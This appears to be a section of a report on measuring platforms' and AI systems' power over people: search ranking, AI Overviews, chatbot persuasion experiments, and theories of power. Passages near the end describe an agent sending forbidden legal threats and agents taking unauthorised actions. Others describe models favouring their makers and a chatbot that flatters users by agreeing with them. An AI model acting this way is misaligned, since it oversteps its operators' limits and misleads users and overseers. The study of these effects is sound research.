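Mendler-Dünner and colleagues then estimated how much of a comparison-shopping site's traffic Google could redirect. They supposed that 80 per cent of its visitors come from Google, close to the highest figure in the Commission's decision, and that 70 per cent of those click on the site while it is one of the first two results. They took the 66 per cent loss for the first position and assumed that the loss in second position would be a fifth smaller. Using the smaller loss for both positions gives

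0.8 × 0.7 × (0.8 × 0.66) ≈ 0.30

or about 30 per cent of the site's visitors. In an earlier version of the paper, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues had arrived at 33 per cent because they used a factor of 0.9, halfway between the two positions, where the final version has 0.8.

The calculation is a thought experiment, and its result depends heavily on the assumptions. With the 44 per cent loss from a swap alone, the result falls to about 20 per cent. If only half of the site's visitors come from Google, it is about 18 per cent even with the larger loss. The result could also be higher than 30 per cent. The calculation ignores visitors who find the site lower down the page, and Google could remove the site from its results altogether, which would put most of the 80 per cent at risk.

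The European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion in 2017 for favouring its own comparison-shopping service in 13 European countries (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion*, 2024). Google showed its own service in prominent boxes with pictures, while rival services appeared as plain blue links that its algorithms were prone to demote. In 2021 the General Court upheld the fine but found no proof of even potential harm to competition in general search. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's appeal on 10 September 2024. Google told Euronews (2024) that it had changed its results in 2017 to comply, and that its approach had since brought billions of clicks to more than 800 comparison-shopping services.

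The Court held that Google's conduct was discriminatory in the particular circumstances and was not competition on the merits. It did not hold that dominant companies must always treat rivals' products as well as their own. Measuring performative power can show that Google was able to take visitors away from a rival, but not that doing so was unfair. Putting a better result first may move as many clicks as putting a worse one first, and P would then be the same.

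### When the search engine answers the question

In 2024 Google began placing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, on many of its results pages. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested the effect of these summaries with their own browser extension. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States and followed each for up to two weeks in January and February 2026. One group used Google as normal. For another group, the extension removed the summaries and moved the remaining results up to fill the gap.

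Google produced a summary for about 42 per cent of searches. In those searches, people who saw the summary made an average of 0.38 clicks on ordinary links per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose summary the extension had removed. People clicked no ordinary links in 72 per cent of searches when the summary was shown and 54 per cent when it was removed. When Google produced no summary, the two groups behaved almost identically, which is good evidence that the summaries caused the difference. Agarwal and Sen later revised their estimate of the reduction in clicks from 38 to 39.8 per cent.

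The 18-point difference applies only to searches that show a summary. Across all searches the difference is about 8 points, and it will grow if Google shows summaries more often. Position seems to matter here too. Summaries appeared at the top of the page more than 80 per cent of the time, and they reduced clicks only in that position. But Google chose where to put them, so searches with a summary lower down may have differed in other ways.

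This experiment avoids some of Powermeter's limitations because it had far more participants and tested a change that Google had really made. In Agarwal and Sen's survey, those who went without summaries were just as satisfied with their searches and found information just as easily. More than 95 per cent of participants in the two groups had noticed no change or weren't sure. On this evidence, Google took a large number of visitors away from other websites without making its users' experience much better or worse. Clicks on advertisements did not change noticeably, so the immediate benefit to Google is also unclear.

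The extension sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's conversational search interface, whenever they searched. Many of them uninstalled the extension or found ways around it, so Agarwal and Sen treat this part of the study as exploratory. Still, people accepted a summary above the usual results, while the more drastic change made many look for an outside option.

The summaries link to their sources, but few people follow the links. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which analysed browsing records, found that people clicked these links in only about 1 per cent of visits to pages with a summary. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) notes, however, that another study found more activity on the discussion site Reddit, and suggests that this may be because the summaries cite it so often. Wikipedia saw no such gain. A company can therefore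 influence which websites lose visitors, and how many, through the way it designs its summaries.

A summary can also broaden what people read. In autumn 2024 the *Washington Post* placed an AI answer above the results of its own site search for 10,922 of 37,561 readers. Both versions of the search drew only on *Post* articles. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) found that the answers spread readers' collective attention over a more diverse set of articles.

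### More than clicks

People worry about platforms mostly because they might change what users think and buy, and effects on clicks are a poor guide to either. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of 1,256 users of the social network X during the American election campaign of 2024. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved these posts far down some participants' feeds, which reduced their exposure to them by 91 per cent, and added more of them to other participants' feeds.

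After a week, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those with unaltered feeds. People who saw more of them felt about 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues calculate that each effect equals roughly three years of change in Americans' feelings about the other party. That makes both effects politically interesting, but 2 degrees is a small response to the removal of nearly all such posts. X evidently has much more power over what its users see than over how they feel about their opponents, at least within a week.

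The rearranged feeds had no significant effect on how long people spent on X or how often they reposted and liked posts. X could perhaps make either change without losing much business, but it would have little commercial reason to choose one over the other. P would include the change in feelings in both cases, even if the company gained nothing from it.

Search summaries can also change opinions, an effect that an experiment counting only clicks would not detect. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), about 2,000 people saw a mock results page on a public issue, in most cases with an AI summary that emphasised either benefits or harms. The emphasis affected their attitudes, their intentions and the policies they supported, even when the summary appeared halfway down the page.

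Ranking may affect purchases less than Powermeter's results suggest. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book, after randomly designating a fifth of the titles as sponsored. When a search page ranked the sponsored books near the top, 22.4 per cent of people chose one, hardly more than the 20 per cent expected by chance. The share rose only to 26.8 per cent with a chatbot that listed those books first, but to 61.2 per cent when the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people. Clicking on a link takes almost no effort, whereas people may look more carefully before choosing a book, which could explain why ranking mattered so much less here than on Google. Experiments that only rearrange results cannot measure persuasion, which is a separate means of influence.

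Salvi and colleagues also checked whether the chatbot had left people with books they didn't want. Participants could swap their book for $1, and about a third kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. On this measure, the persuaded participants were no worse off, but the test is weak because most people in every group preferred the dollar. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot.

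A shopping assistant might steer people without promoting anything. Suppose it asks a customer only about battery life because the sponsored phone has the best battery. The customer answers honestly, and the assistant recommends the phone that best fits the answer, even if the customer cares more about the camera. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested this kind of steering with synthetic shopping data, so its effect on real customers is unknown. An auditor who examined only the final ranking would find nothing wrong. To estimate the company's performative power, the auditor would have to include its choice of questions in F.

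Companies are much better placed than outsiders to find out which of these methods work. In September 2023, the month Powermeter began collecting data from its 85 participants, a platform where people search for apps began an experiment on about a tenth of its users. It randomly assigned them to see between one and six advertisements per search. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) describes the results for 5,057,952 users and more than 26 million searches over 66 days. A company that can experiment on this scale can compare many algorithms and measure effects far too small to detect with Powermeter. To estimate the company's power equally well, regulators would need access to its own experiments.

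## How far do conversations with AI change what people believe and do?

Putting sponsored e-books at the top of a page hardly changed what people chose, but a chatbot instructed to persuade them changed their choices a great deal. Researchers have also tested whether chatbots can change people's politics, donations and investments. Most of these experiments randomly assign participants to talk to either a chatbot that argues for something or one that discusses an unrelated subject. The difference between the two groups afterwards is an estimate of power over the participants in Dahl's sense.

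The estimate's meaning depends on what the researchers measured. If they count signatures on a petition, the difference is M itself. But a 10-point difference in how strongly people agree with a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, is not an M of 0.1, because everyone may have moved by 10 points without changing sides, or a tenth of them may have gone from total disagreement to total agreement. People who change their opinion may also never act on it.

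### Arguing about politics

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a study published in *Science*, collected 76,977 responses from adults in the UK. Participants rated a political statement, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular side, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved people 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with a control group. People who had disagreed at the start moved by 15.2 points. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

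The control group shows what these people would otherwise have thought, which is much harder to find out for the lifelong influences that interested Lukes.

Models were most persuasive when told to provide facts and evidence. This instruction worked 27 per cent better than simply telling a model to be as persuasive as it could, while telling it to appeal to people's moral values worked worse. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point.

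*Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, *Nature*) examined whether conversations with AI change voters' support for election candidates. In the main experiment, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect lasted a month. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the effect was not huge but was substantially larger than one would expect from campaign advertisements.

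When the same team tested a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double figures. Most Americans had probably made up their minds about Trump long before the experiment, but far fewer had settled views on psychedelics. Conversations with AI can therefore give a campaign a lot of power over one political choice and little over another.

The *Nature* study measured opinions and voting intentions, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), so it cannot show whether anyone voted differently. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. This may have made some of them wary and led others to play along.

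*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailoring a message to its reader nor letting people discuss the issue with the AI was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The result on tailoring matches that of the much larger British study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, but that study found that talking to GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word text it had written.

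### AI against champion debaters

A campaign without a chatbot might hire canvassers instead, so the power it gains from AI is the chatbot's effect minus the canvassers' effect. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Participants discussed a policy in writing with either an AI model or a human persuader, and the researchers offered prizes of up to £1,000 to the best performers among the more skilled human persuaders.

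| Persuader | Preparation | Effect on opinions, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Seven days' notice, after about 10,000 conversations in a typical career | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
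| Debaters who returned for coaching | About eight more hours, studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI models | An instruction to provide information | About 13 |

In the experiments with the public and the debaters, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the models produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The lead may therefore be smaller in phone calls, because listeners can't skim what the AI says.

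In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, usually about ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Any measurable effect so long after a conversation of about 14 minutes is remarkable.

### From opinions to actions

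In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) gave 14,779 UK adults the chance to sign a real petition with their own name and email address. Talking to an AI that supported the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment (M ≈ 0.13) and 19.7 points in the second (M ≈ 0.20).

Signing a petition takes little effort. Participants in the first experiment could also click on the screen up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation behind the petition. The conversation added only 2.3 clicks on average, and this effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

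The strategies that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Telling the model to give facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions, but it had the smallest effect of the eight on signing, at 16.2 points. Letting the model choose among all the techniques had the largest, at 23.7 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An AI can evidently get people to act without changing what they want, and experiments that measure only opinions will not detect this.

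Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also compared AI with professional canvassers at raising money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised funds for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by 21 pence. Much of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts, since it raised the share of people who gave anything by only 6 percentage points more than the canvassers did. When participants had another chance to donate four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect of either conversation.

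### Subscriptions and stocks

Few of these experiments involve real customers, but *Persuasive or Neutral?* (Jirpongopas, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) does. It varied the tone of a chatbot on Tern, a holiday-planning website, by randomly assigning it instructions to sound enthusiastic, instructions to sound neutral, or no instructions about tone.

| Chatbot's tone | Users who chatted | Bought a subscription | Clicked a link that could earn Tern commission |
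|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic | 86 | 13 (15%) | 17 (20%) |
| Neutral | 105 | 15 (14%) | 21 (20%) |
| No instruction | 91 | 5 (5%) | 18 (20%) |

Tern has considerable power over its users if changing a sentence in a chatbot's instructions raises the chance of a purchase by 9 or 10 points, but that result depends on 33 subscribers. With one more subscriber in the last group, the difference between it and the enthusiastic group would not have been statistically significant by the same test. It is also hard to see why two opposite tones would both increase sales, and the share of users who clicked on links did not change. Everyone in the comparison used the chatbot, so the experiment cannot show whether offering a chatbot increases sales.

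Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, discuss them with an AI model, and rank them again. The model argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, but presented it as its own judgement. For half the participants, it linked its arguments to personal details such as their job, income, age and values. In this group, 59.2 per cent changed their ranking, compared with 35.0 per cent of the others, and their new rankings were closer to the model's. Matching the model's writing style to the participant's personality had no reliable effect.

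The 24-point difference is between personalised and ordinary AI advice, not between personalised advice and no advice, and nobody had to buy any shares. Still, personal details mattered much more here than in the political experiments. This may be because someone's age and income affect which investment suits them, but have less to do with whether a policy is right.

Participants who received personalised arguments noticed that the AI had influenced them more, but they did not rate it as more trustworthy, intelligent or likely to be right. A company or regulator that relied on such ratings would probably not notice that the AI had become more influential.

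### Advisers that are always wrong

People who use the same assistant every day have a chance to learn how reliable it is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. In the first of four experiments, 123 students answered questions about science, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI model. On the first four, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The students learned the right answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they had been unsure about, the model always disagreed with them.

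The model persuaded 95 per cent of the students it had always advised correctly and 61 per cent of those it had misled four times in a row. The last question had no control group, but the researchers estimated from the students' stated confidence that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance, which would make M roughly 0.55 for the reliable adviser and 0.2 for the unreliable one. A good record was an equally effective base of power for false advice, since the previously reliable model persuaded 96 per cent of students when it argued for a wrong answer.

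Students in this experiment at least grew more wary of the bad adviser, but people who got no feedback did not. Across the four experiments, participants who were told the right answers followed helpful models 67 per cent of the time and unhelpful ones 21 per cent. Those who were not told followed helpful models 38 per cent of the time and unhelpful ones 48 per cent. Someone who asks an AI about politics, a career or a marriage seldom finds out quickly whether the advice was right, so the results without feedback are probably the better guide to such conversations.

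### Whose power do these effects show?

The models in the persuasion experiments argued for whichever side the researchers assigned them. The results therefore show what someone who controls a chatbot's instructions, such as a campaign manager, a shop owner or a fraudster, could do with it. They leave open whether an AI could hold power itself.

A company's training choices also affect how persuasive its model is. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size but had received different training, and one was 3.5 points more persuasive than the other. They also improved a small, freely available model by training a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and using only that reply. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of the older GPT-4o. People with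 modest resources can therefore build persuasive models too, so a developer of popular models cannot keep this kind of power to itself.

But if rival campaigns all use the same few models, much of the power may pass to the suppliers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that suppliers could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the models.

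AI companies have an interest in what their models tell people about them. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) gave 21 models 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked for their views in 25 ways. Other models then scored how favourable each answer was, without being told which model wrote it. Finke and Casper called a company's models partial if they were more favourable to their own maker than expected from how they treated other companies and how other models treated the same stories. A score of 0 means no partiality, and 1 would mean entirely favourable answers about the maker and entirely unfavourable ones about the other companies.

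| Company | Models tested | Partiality |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4.3, Grok 4.20, Grok Build 0.1 | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro, V3.2, R1 | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4 | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120B | 0.036 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.6 Plus, Qwen3.6 Flash, Qwen3 235B | 0.004 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3 70B | −0.003 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma 4 31B, Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.011 |

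The evidence of partiality is strong for the first four companies, and there is none for the other three. In one example, Grok 4.3 read a blog post about how Grok had consulted Elon Musk's posts before answering a question on Israel and Gaza. Grok 4.3 told the user this was no reason to treat xAI differently. For each of the four companies, the newest model was the least partial. Either the bias is shrinking or newer models are better at recognising a test.

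Finke and Casper do not know why the bias exists. A company might have trained it in deliberately or produced it by accident, for instance by training on its own employees' writing. The models might also have developed a tendency to protect their makers without anyone training them to. The cause matters under Weber's definition of power but not under Dahl's. But even under Dahl's definition, the bias amounts to power only if it changes somebody's behaviour or beliefs, and this study measured only what the models wrote. To estimate xAI's power over opinions of xAI, researchers would have to randomly assign people to discuss the company with Grok or another firm's model, then compare their opinions.

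### Is a good reason a form of power?

If a chatbot tells a man that two of his medicines are dangerous to take together, and he stops taking one, he has done something he would not otherwise have done. This is power by Dahl's definition, though many people would say the chatbot has simply helped him.

Both descriptions are correct, since power in Dahl's sense need not be bad. To judge whether the influence was acceptable, we also need to know how it worked. Coercion, in Nozick's sense, relies on threats. Persuasion gives people reasons that they can weigh. Manipulation is harder to define. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes it as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions.

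This definition leaves out some familiar cases, such as a relative who openly makes someone feel guilty, but it fits the stock-ranking experiment. The model used the same facts the participants could see, and its arguments may have been reasonable. But participants thought they were hearing the model's honest judgement, when the researchers had picked the ranking before the conversation began.

The experiments cast some doubt on the usual defence of persuasion, that people can reject a bad argument. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether participants suspected lying. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. In the students' first experiment, the model was no less successful when it argued for wrong answers.

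When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. But someone who wants only to win has little reason to check the facts. Telling the newer GPT-4o to use information made it more persuasive, but the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. If listeners can't tell which claims are accurate, the people who build and instruct the chatbot largely determine whether a conversation informs or misleads them.

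Telling people more about a chatbot may make it less persuasive, depending on what they learn. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. But *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less able to correct people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased. People seem to care more about a chatbot's political bias than about whether it is a machine. In that experiment, suspicion of bias also made people less likely to accept the view that most economists hold.

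Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also cause them to take a decision "that they would not have otherwise taken", and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A second ban covers systems that distort behaviour in a harmful way by exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation, even without deceptive techniques.

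The quoted words are nearly the same as Dahl's, but the Act adds several conditions. In the petition experiments, models instructed not to reveal that they were trying to persuade anyone changed what many people did. This would probably still be lawful outside a study, because signing a petition to protect trees does the signer no significant harm. The ban would be much more likely to cover a chatbot that hid the risks of an investment from pensioners who then lost their savings. According to the Act's preamble, ordinary advertising that complies with the law is not in itself harmful manipulation.

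Even in a strong case, it may be hard to prove that a particular person would have decided differently. In the second petition experiment, about 20 more people in every 100 signed after talking to the AI, but the results don't show which people those were. Such a comparison might still be useful evidence, because Article 5 also protects groups.

### Outside the laboratory

Researchers paid most of these participants to talk to an AI, but a campaign would need people to do so unpaid. Of the 5,212 people who visited Tern during the experiment, only 282 chatted with its AI, although they had come to the site for help with a holiday. Fewer would presumably want to argue about tax with a political party's chatbot. If 5 per cent of voters did so and moved by 13 points, average opinion would shift by 0.65 points. If that shift faded as much as the effect in the ten-month follow-up, less than 0.1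 points would remain, and opponents' chatbots could cancel out some of that.

These figures suggest that a campaign is unlikely to transform public opinion just by buying access to a persuasive model. They are less reassuring about companies that run popular assistants, because those companies already have an audience. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. The companies could also influence the same person many times, whereas the experiments on opinions measured the effects of very few conversations. Nobody yet knows whether such effects would add up over months of use or whether people would stop responding.

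There is good evidence that whoever instructs a chatbot can change the opinions of people who talk to it, and can get some of them to sign a petition or give away a few pence. Claims about votes, savings or careers go well beyond this evidence, because those decisions matter more to people and they have longer to hear other views. The best way to measure an AI company's power would be to change its assistant's instructions for a random group of ordinary users and track what they did for a year. Only the company could easily do this, and doing it without the users' consent would be hard to justify.

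## Can an AI system have power over people, or only those who run it?

In the persuasion experiments, researchers chose what each chatbot argued for, so the power belonged to whoever gave the instructions. A system that chose its own aims or methods would be harder to classify. Dahl avoided such cases by limiting power to relations among people. He knew that people also speak of power in relations with animals and objects, but he thought the social theory he drew on was interesting only when it dealt with human beings.

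Nothing else in the definition requires A to be human. A has to act before B responds, the two need some connection, and A's act has to change the probability of B's response. A chatbot can meet these conditions, but so can a traffic light. If a city replaced Dahl's policeman with a traffic light, drivers would stop at red and M would be close to 1. Most people would still say that the city's traffic department had the power and used the light to exercise it. A thunderstorm also changes what people do. Anyone who drops the restriction to humans therefore needs another way to exclude traffic lights and storms.

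### Effective control

As a rough guide, Lazar suggests in *Automatic Authorities* that A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. "Affect" is broader than Dahl's "get B to do", since Lazar counts breaking someone's arm as power over them in its own right. For power in Dahl's sense, A has to be able to change what B does.

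"Could do otherwise" is the hardest part to interpret. Gilabert, in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, holds that agents have power over an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. It is doubtful that any AI system qualifies if "voluntarily" requires a human-like will. But requiring only that a different input would produce a different output is too weak, because even a thermostat meets that condition. A sensible middle position is that A chooses among actions according to their likely results, and would choose differently if those results changed.

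A school might install a web filter that blocks every page containing a word from a fixed list. The filter affects what pupils read, but it would block the same pages whatever the results, and the school can edit the list in a minute. Lazar would treat the filter as a tool and say that the people who installed it have power over the pupils.

A video site's recommender system is a less clear case. Engineers set its goal, perhaps more minutes watched, but it learns from data which videos achieve that goal, and nobody reviews most of its choices. Lazar thinks a system may itself exercise power if it learns its own rules and works at a speed and scale that its designers can't effectively control. Whether the power belongs to the system or the company may differ from one effect to another. Suppose the system starts recommending alarming videos about vaccines because they keep people watching.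 Nobody at the company chose this, and nobody can stop it until someone notices. Once the engineers know about it and could fix it in an afternoon, the company has effective control, and if the recommendations continue, the power is the company's.

Suppose a firm gives an AI agent an email account and tells it to get customers to pay overdue bills. The agent decides whom to contact, what discount to offer and when to mention lawyers. If a manager approves each message, the manager is in control. But suppose the agent sends 5,000 messages overnight, including legal threats that the firm had forbidden, and some customers pay because of them. The agent changed what those customers did, could have written something else, and was under nobody's effective control. By Lazar's test, it had power over those customers that night. During 2026, AI developers disclosed several cases in which their agents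 took actions nobody had authorised, so the people who run such systems do not always have effective control.

Lazar regards chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as "pretty clear cases" of systems that exercise power over their users. This seems hasty, because whoever writes a chatbot's instructions has a good deal of control over what it argues for. But nobody chooses its individual sentences, and a false claim that the operator neither wanted nor noticed may still change what a user does. The case that the chatbot itself has power is strongest for effects like this.

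Having power in this sense does not make a system conscious, or a moral agent that could deserve praise or blame. Lazar points out that power, consciousness and moral agency have quite different conditions, and familiar cases support him. A screaming toddler can get two adults to leave a restaurant, but nobody holds her morally responsible. Companies have power over their staff, but few people think companies are conscious.

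A system's power also does not excuse the people who deployed it. If a man lets an aggressive dog run loose in a park and families stay away, he is to blame because he gave up control. Likewise, the firm is to blame for the overnight emails, even though the agent was what the customers had to deal with.

### Does A have to want the result?

M does not depend on A's wishes, so an AI system can have power on this measure even if it has no wishes. Scholars disagree about whether Dahl intended this. Lukes thinks the original definition was broad enough to include accidental influence. Baldwin replies that this is not self-evident, because "getting" someone to do something ordinarily implies a purpose, as when a parent tells a son to get a haircut. The 1957 article gives each of them some support, because Dahl wrote of A's "power attempts" but also stated that M is independent of A's intent.

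Dahl's later definition was narrower. The sixth edition of *Modern Political Analysis* (2003), which he wrote with Bruce Stinebrickner, uses "influence" as its general term and requires the effect on B to match what the influencer wants. The father whose son goes swimming when told to mow the lawn has an M of −1, but he has no influence in this later sense.

The difference matters for effects that are by-products of training. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to give answers that users rate highly, and it learns to agree with users because they like agreement. Of every 100 people who tell it they are thinking of leaving their job, 12 resign within a month. If the chatbot had not learned to agree, 7 would have resigned. For the company's decision to release the version that learned to agree, M is 0.12 − 0.07 = 0.05.

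By the 2003 definition, the company has no influence over the resignations, because it did not want them. It does have influence over how often people use the chatbot, if it hoped that pleasant answers would bring them back and they do. Whether the chatbot has influence depends on what it wants, if anything. Its training rewarded high ratings, so the best candidate is approval, and the resignations are only a side effect of getting it. On this view, nobody had influence over the decision of the five extra people in every hundred who left their jobs.

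Suppose a recruitment agency buys the chatbot and keeps it agreeable because resignations bring in business. The agency has influence by both definitions, although the software and its users behave exactly as before. The later definition helps identify who is using an effect on purpose. But a regulator who relied on it would overlook the resignations until someone had a motive for causing them, so it is better to measure the effect first and then ask whether anyone wanted it.

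An observer can attribute wishes to a system based on its behaviour, without guessing about its inner life. If the debt-collecting agent switches to text messages when customers ignore its emails, and stops writing as soon as they pay, an observer can reasonably describe payment as its goal. An investigator could test this by blocking one method and seeing whether the agent finds another. The agreeable chatbot would probably fail a similar test of whether it aims to make users resign, since it would do nothing to bring about resignations if users stopped asking about work.

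### Paying a program for its influence

Computer scientists have written a close relative of Dahl's definition into the training of AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded programs partly for changing what other programs did. They called each program an agent, and gave agent k a total reward of

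r = αe + βc

Here e is the ordinary reward from the game, c is the reward for influence, and α and β set how much each counts. The influence reward is

c = Σ_{j≠k} D_KL[ p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j) ]

The first distribution, p(a_j | a_k, s_j), gives the probability of each action by agent j in situation s_j, given what k has just done. The second is what j would do on average over all the actions k might have taken, weighted by how likely k was to take them. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first distribution is from the second:

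D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)]

Suppose k either moves or stands still, each half of the time. Agent j walks towards the orchard with probability 0.9 if k moves and 0.1 if k stands still, so on average it does so with probability 0.5. When k moves, its influence reward is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

If j ignored k, the two distributions would be the same and the reward would be 0. The reward is never negative, so it shows that j's behaviour changed but not whether the change suited k. Like M, the reward does not involve intention.

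M compares moving with not moving, which here gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, whereas the influence reward compares moving with k's usual mixture of actions. If k moved 99 per cent of the time, j's average probability would be 0.892, and the reward for moving would fall to about 0.0003, although M would still be 0.8. Standing still, which k would now rarely do, would earn about 1.69. By this standard, a policeman who directs traffic all day has hardly any influence while he is directing it. The reward therefore works as a training signal but would be a poor measure of power as an ability.

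In their basic experiment, Jaques and colleagues could look up what agent j would have done if agent k had acted differently, because j was a program whose decision rule they could read. Researchers who study senators have no such rule to read. In a later version, each agent learned to predict the others' actions and used those predictions to estimate its own influence.

They tested the method in two games, each with five agents that earned a point for every apple they collected. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents clean a river, and agents can't pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly if the agents pick too many. The scores below are the group's total reward at the end of training.

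| Training method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Earlier method: agents lose reward if their scores differ too much | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated from each agent's own predictions | 392 | 588 |

All three kinds of influence reward did better than the ordinary reward, but none beat the earlier method in both games. The earlier method had the advantage of letting agents see one another's scores.

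One agent in Cleanup gained influence in a way that nobody had programmed. It moved only when it was going after an apple, so other agents could tell from its movements whether there was fruit outside their view. In a separate test, one agent was stuck in a box and another could either free it or keep eating apples. Agents with the ordinary reward never opened the box once they had finished learning, while those with the influence reward opened it in 88 per cent of runs.

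The agent that opened the box need not have cared about the one inside, because it was rewarded for greatly changing what the other agent could do. Locking up a free agent might also change its behaviour a great deal, and Jaques and colleagues accept that an agent may be able to influence another in a non-cooperative way. They think this problem does not arise when agents can influence each other only through messages, because a listener that learns only from its own game reward will ignore messages that don't help it. Agents that were more influenced by messages did tend to earn more reward (correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest).

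This reassurance depends on the listener finding out whether a message was useful. The agents played repeatedly, so a speaker that lied would have lost its influence. Jaques and colleagues note that this may not hold when agents meet only once. It also doesn't hold for many conversations with chatbots, because people seldom find out afterwards whether the advice was good.

*Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents* (2021) continued the work on rewards of this kind. The games show that a program can learn to change others' behaviour by methods its designers did not choose, and we can observe this without settling whether the program is conscious. They do not show that AI systems seek power when nobody rewards them for it. The agents influenced other programs, not people, and the researchers could stop them at any time.

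### A fourth kind of actor?

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, go further than Lazar by proposing to treat some AI systems as a fourth kind of societal actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises. In their view, something functions as an actor when others have to arrange their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions that call for a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. Their examples include systems that screen job applicants or detect fraud for banks.

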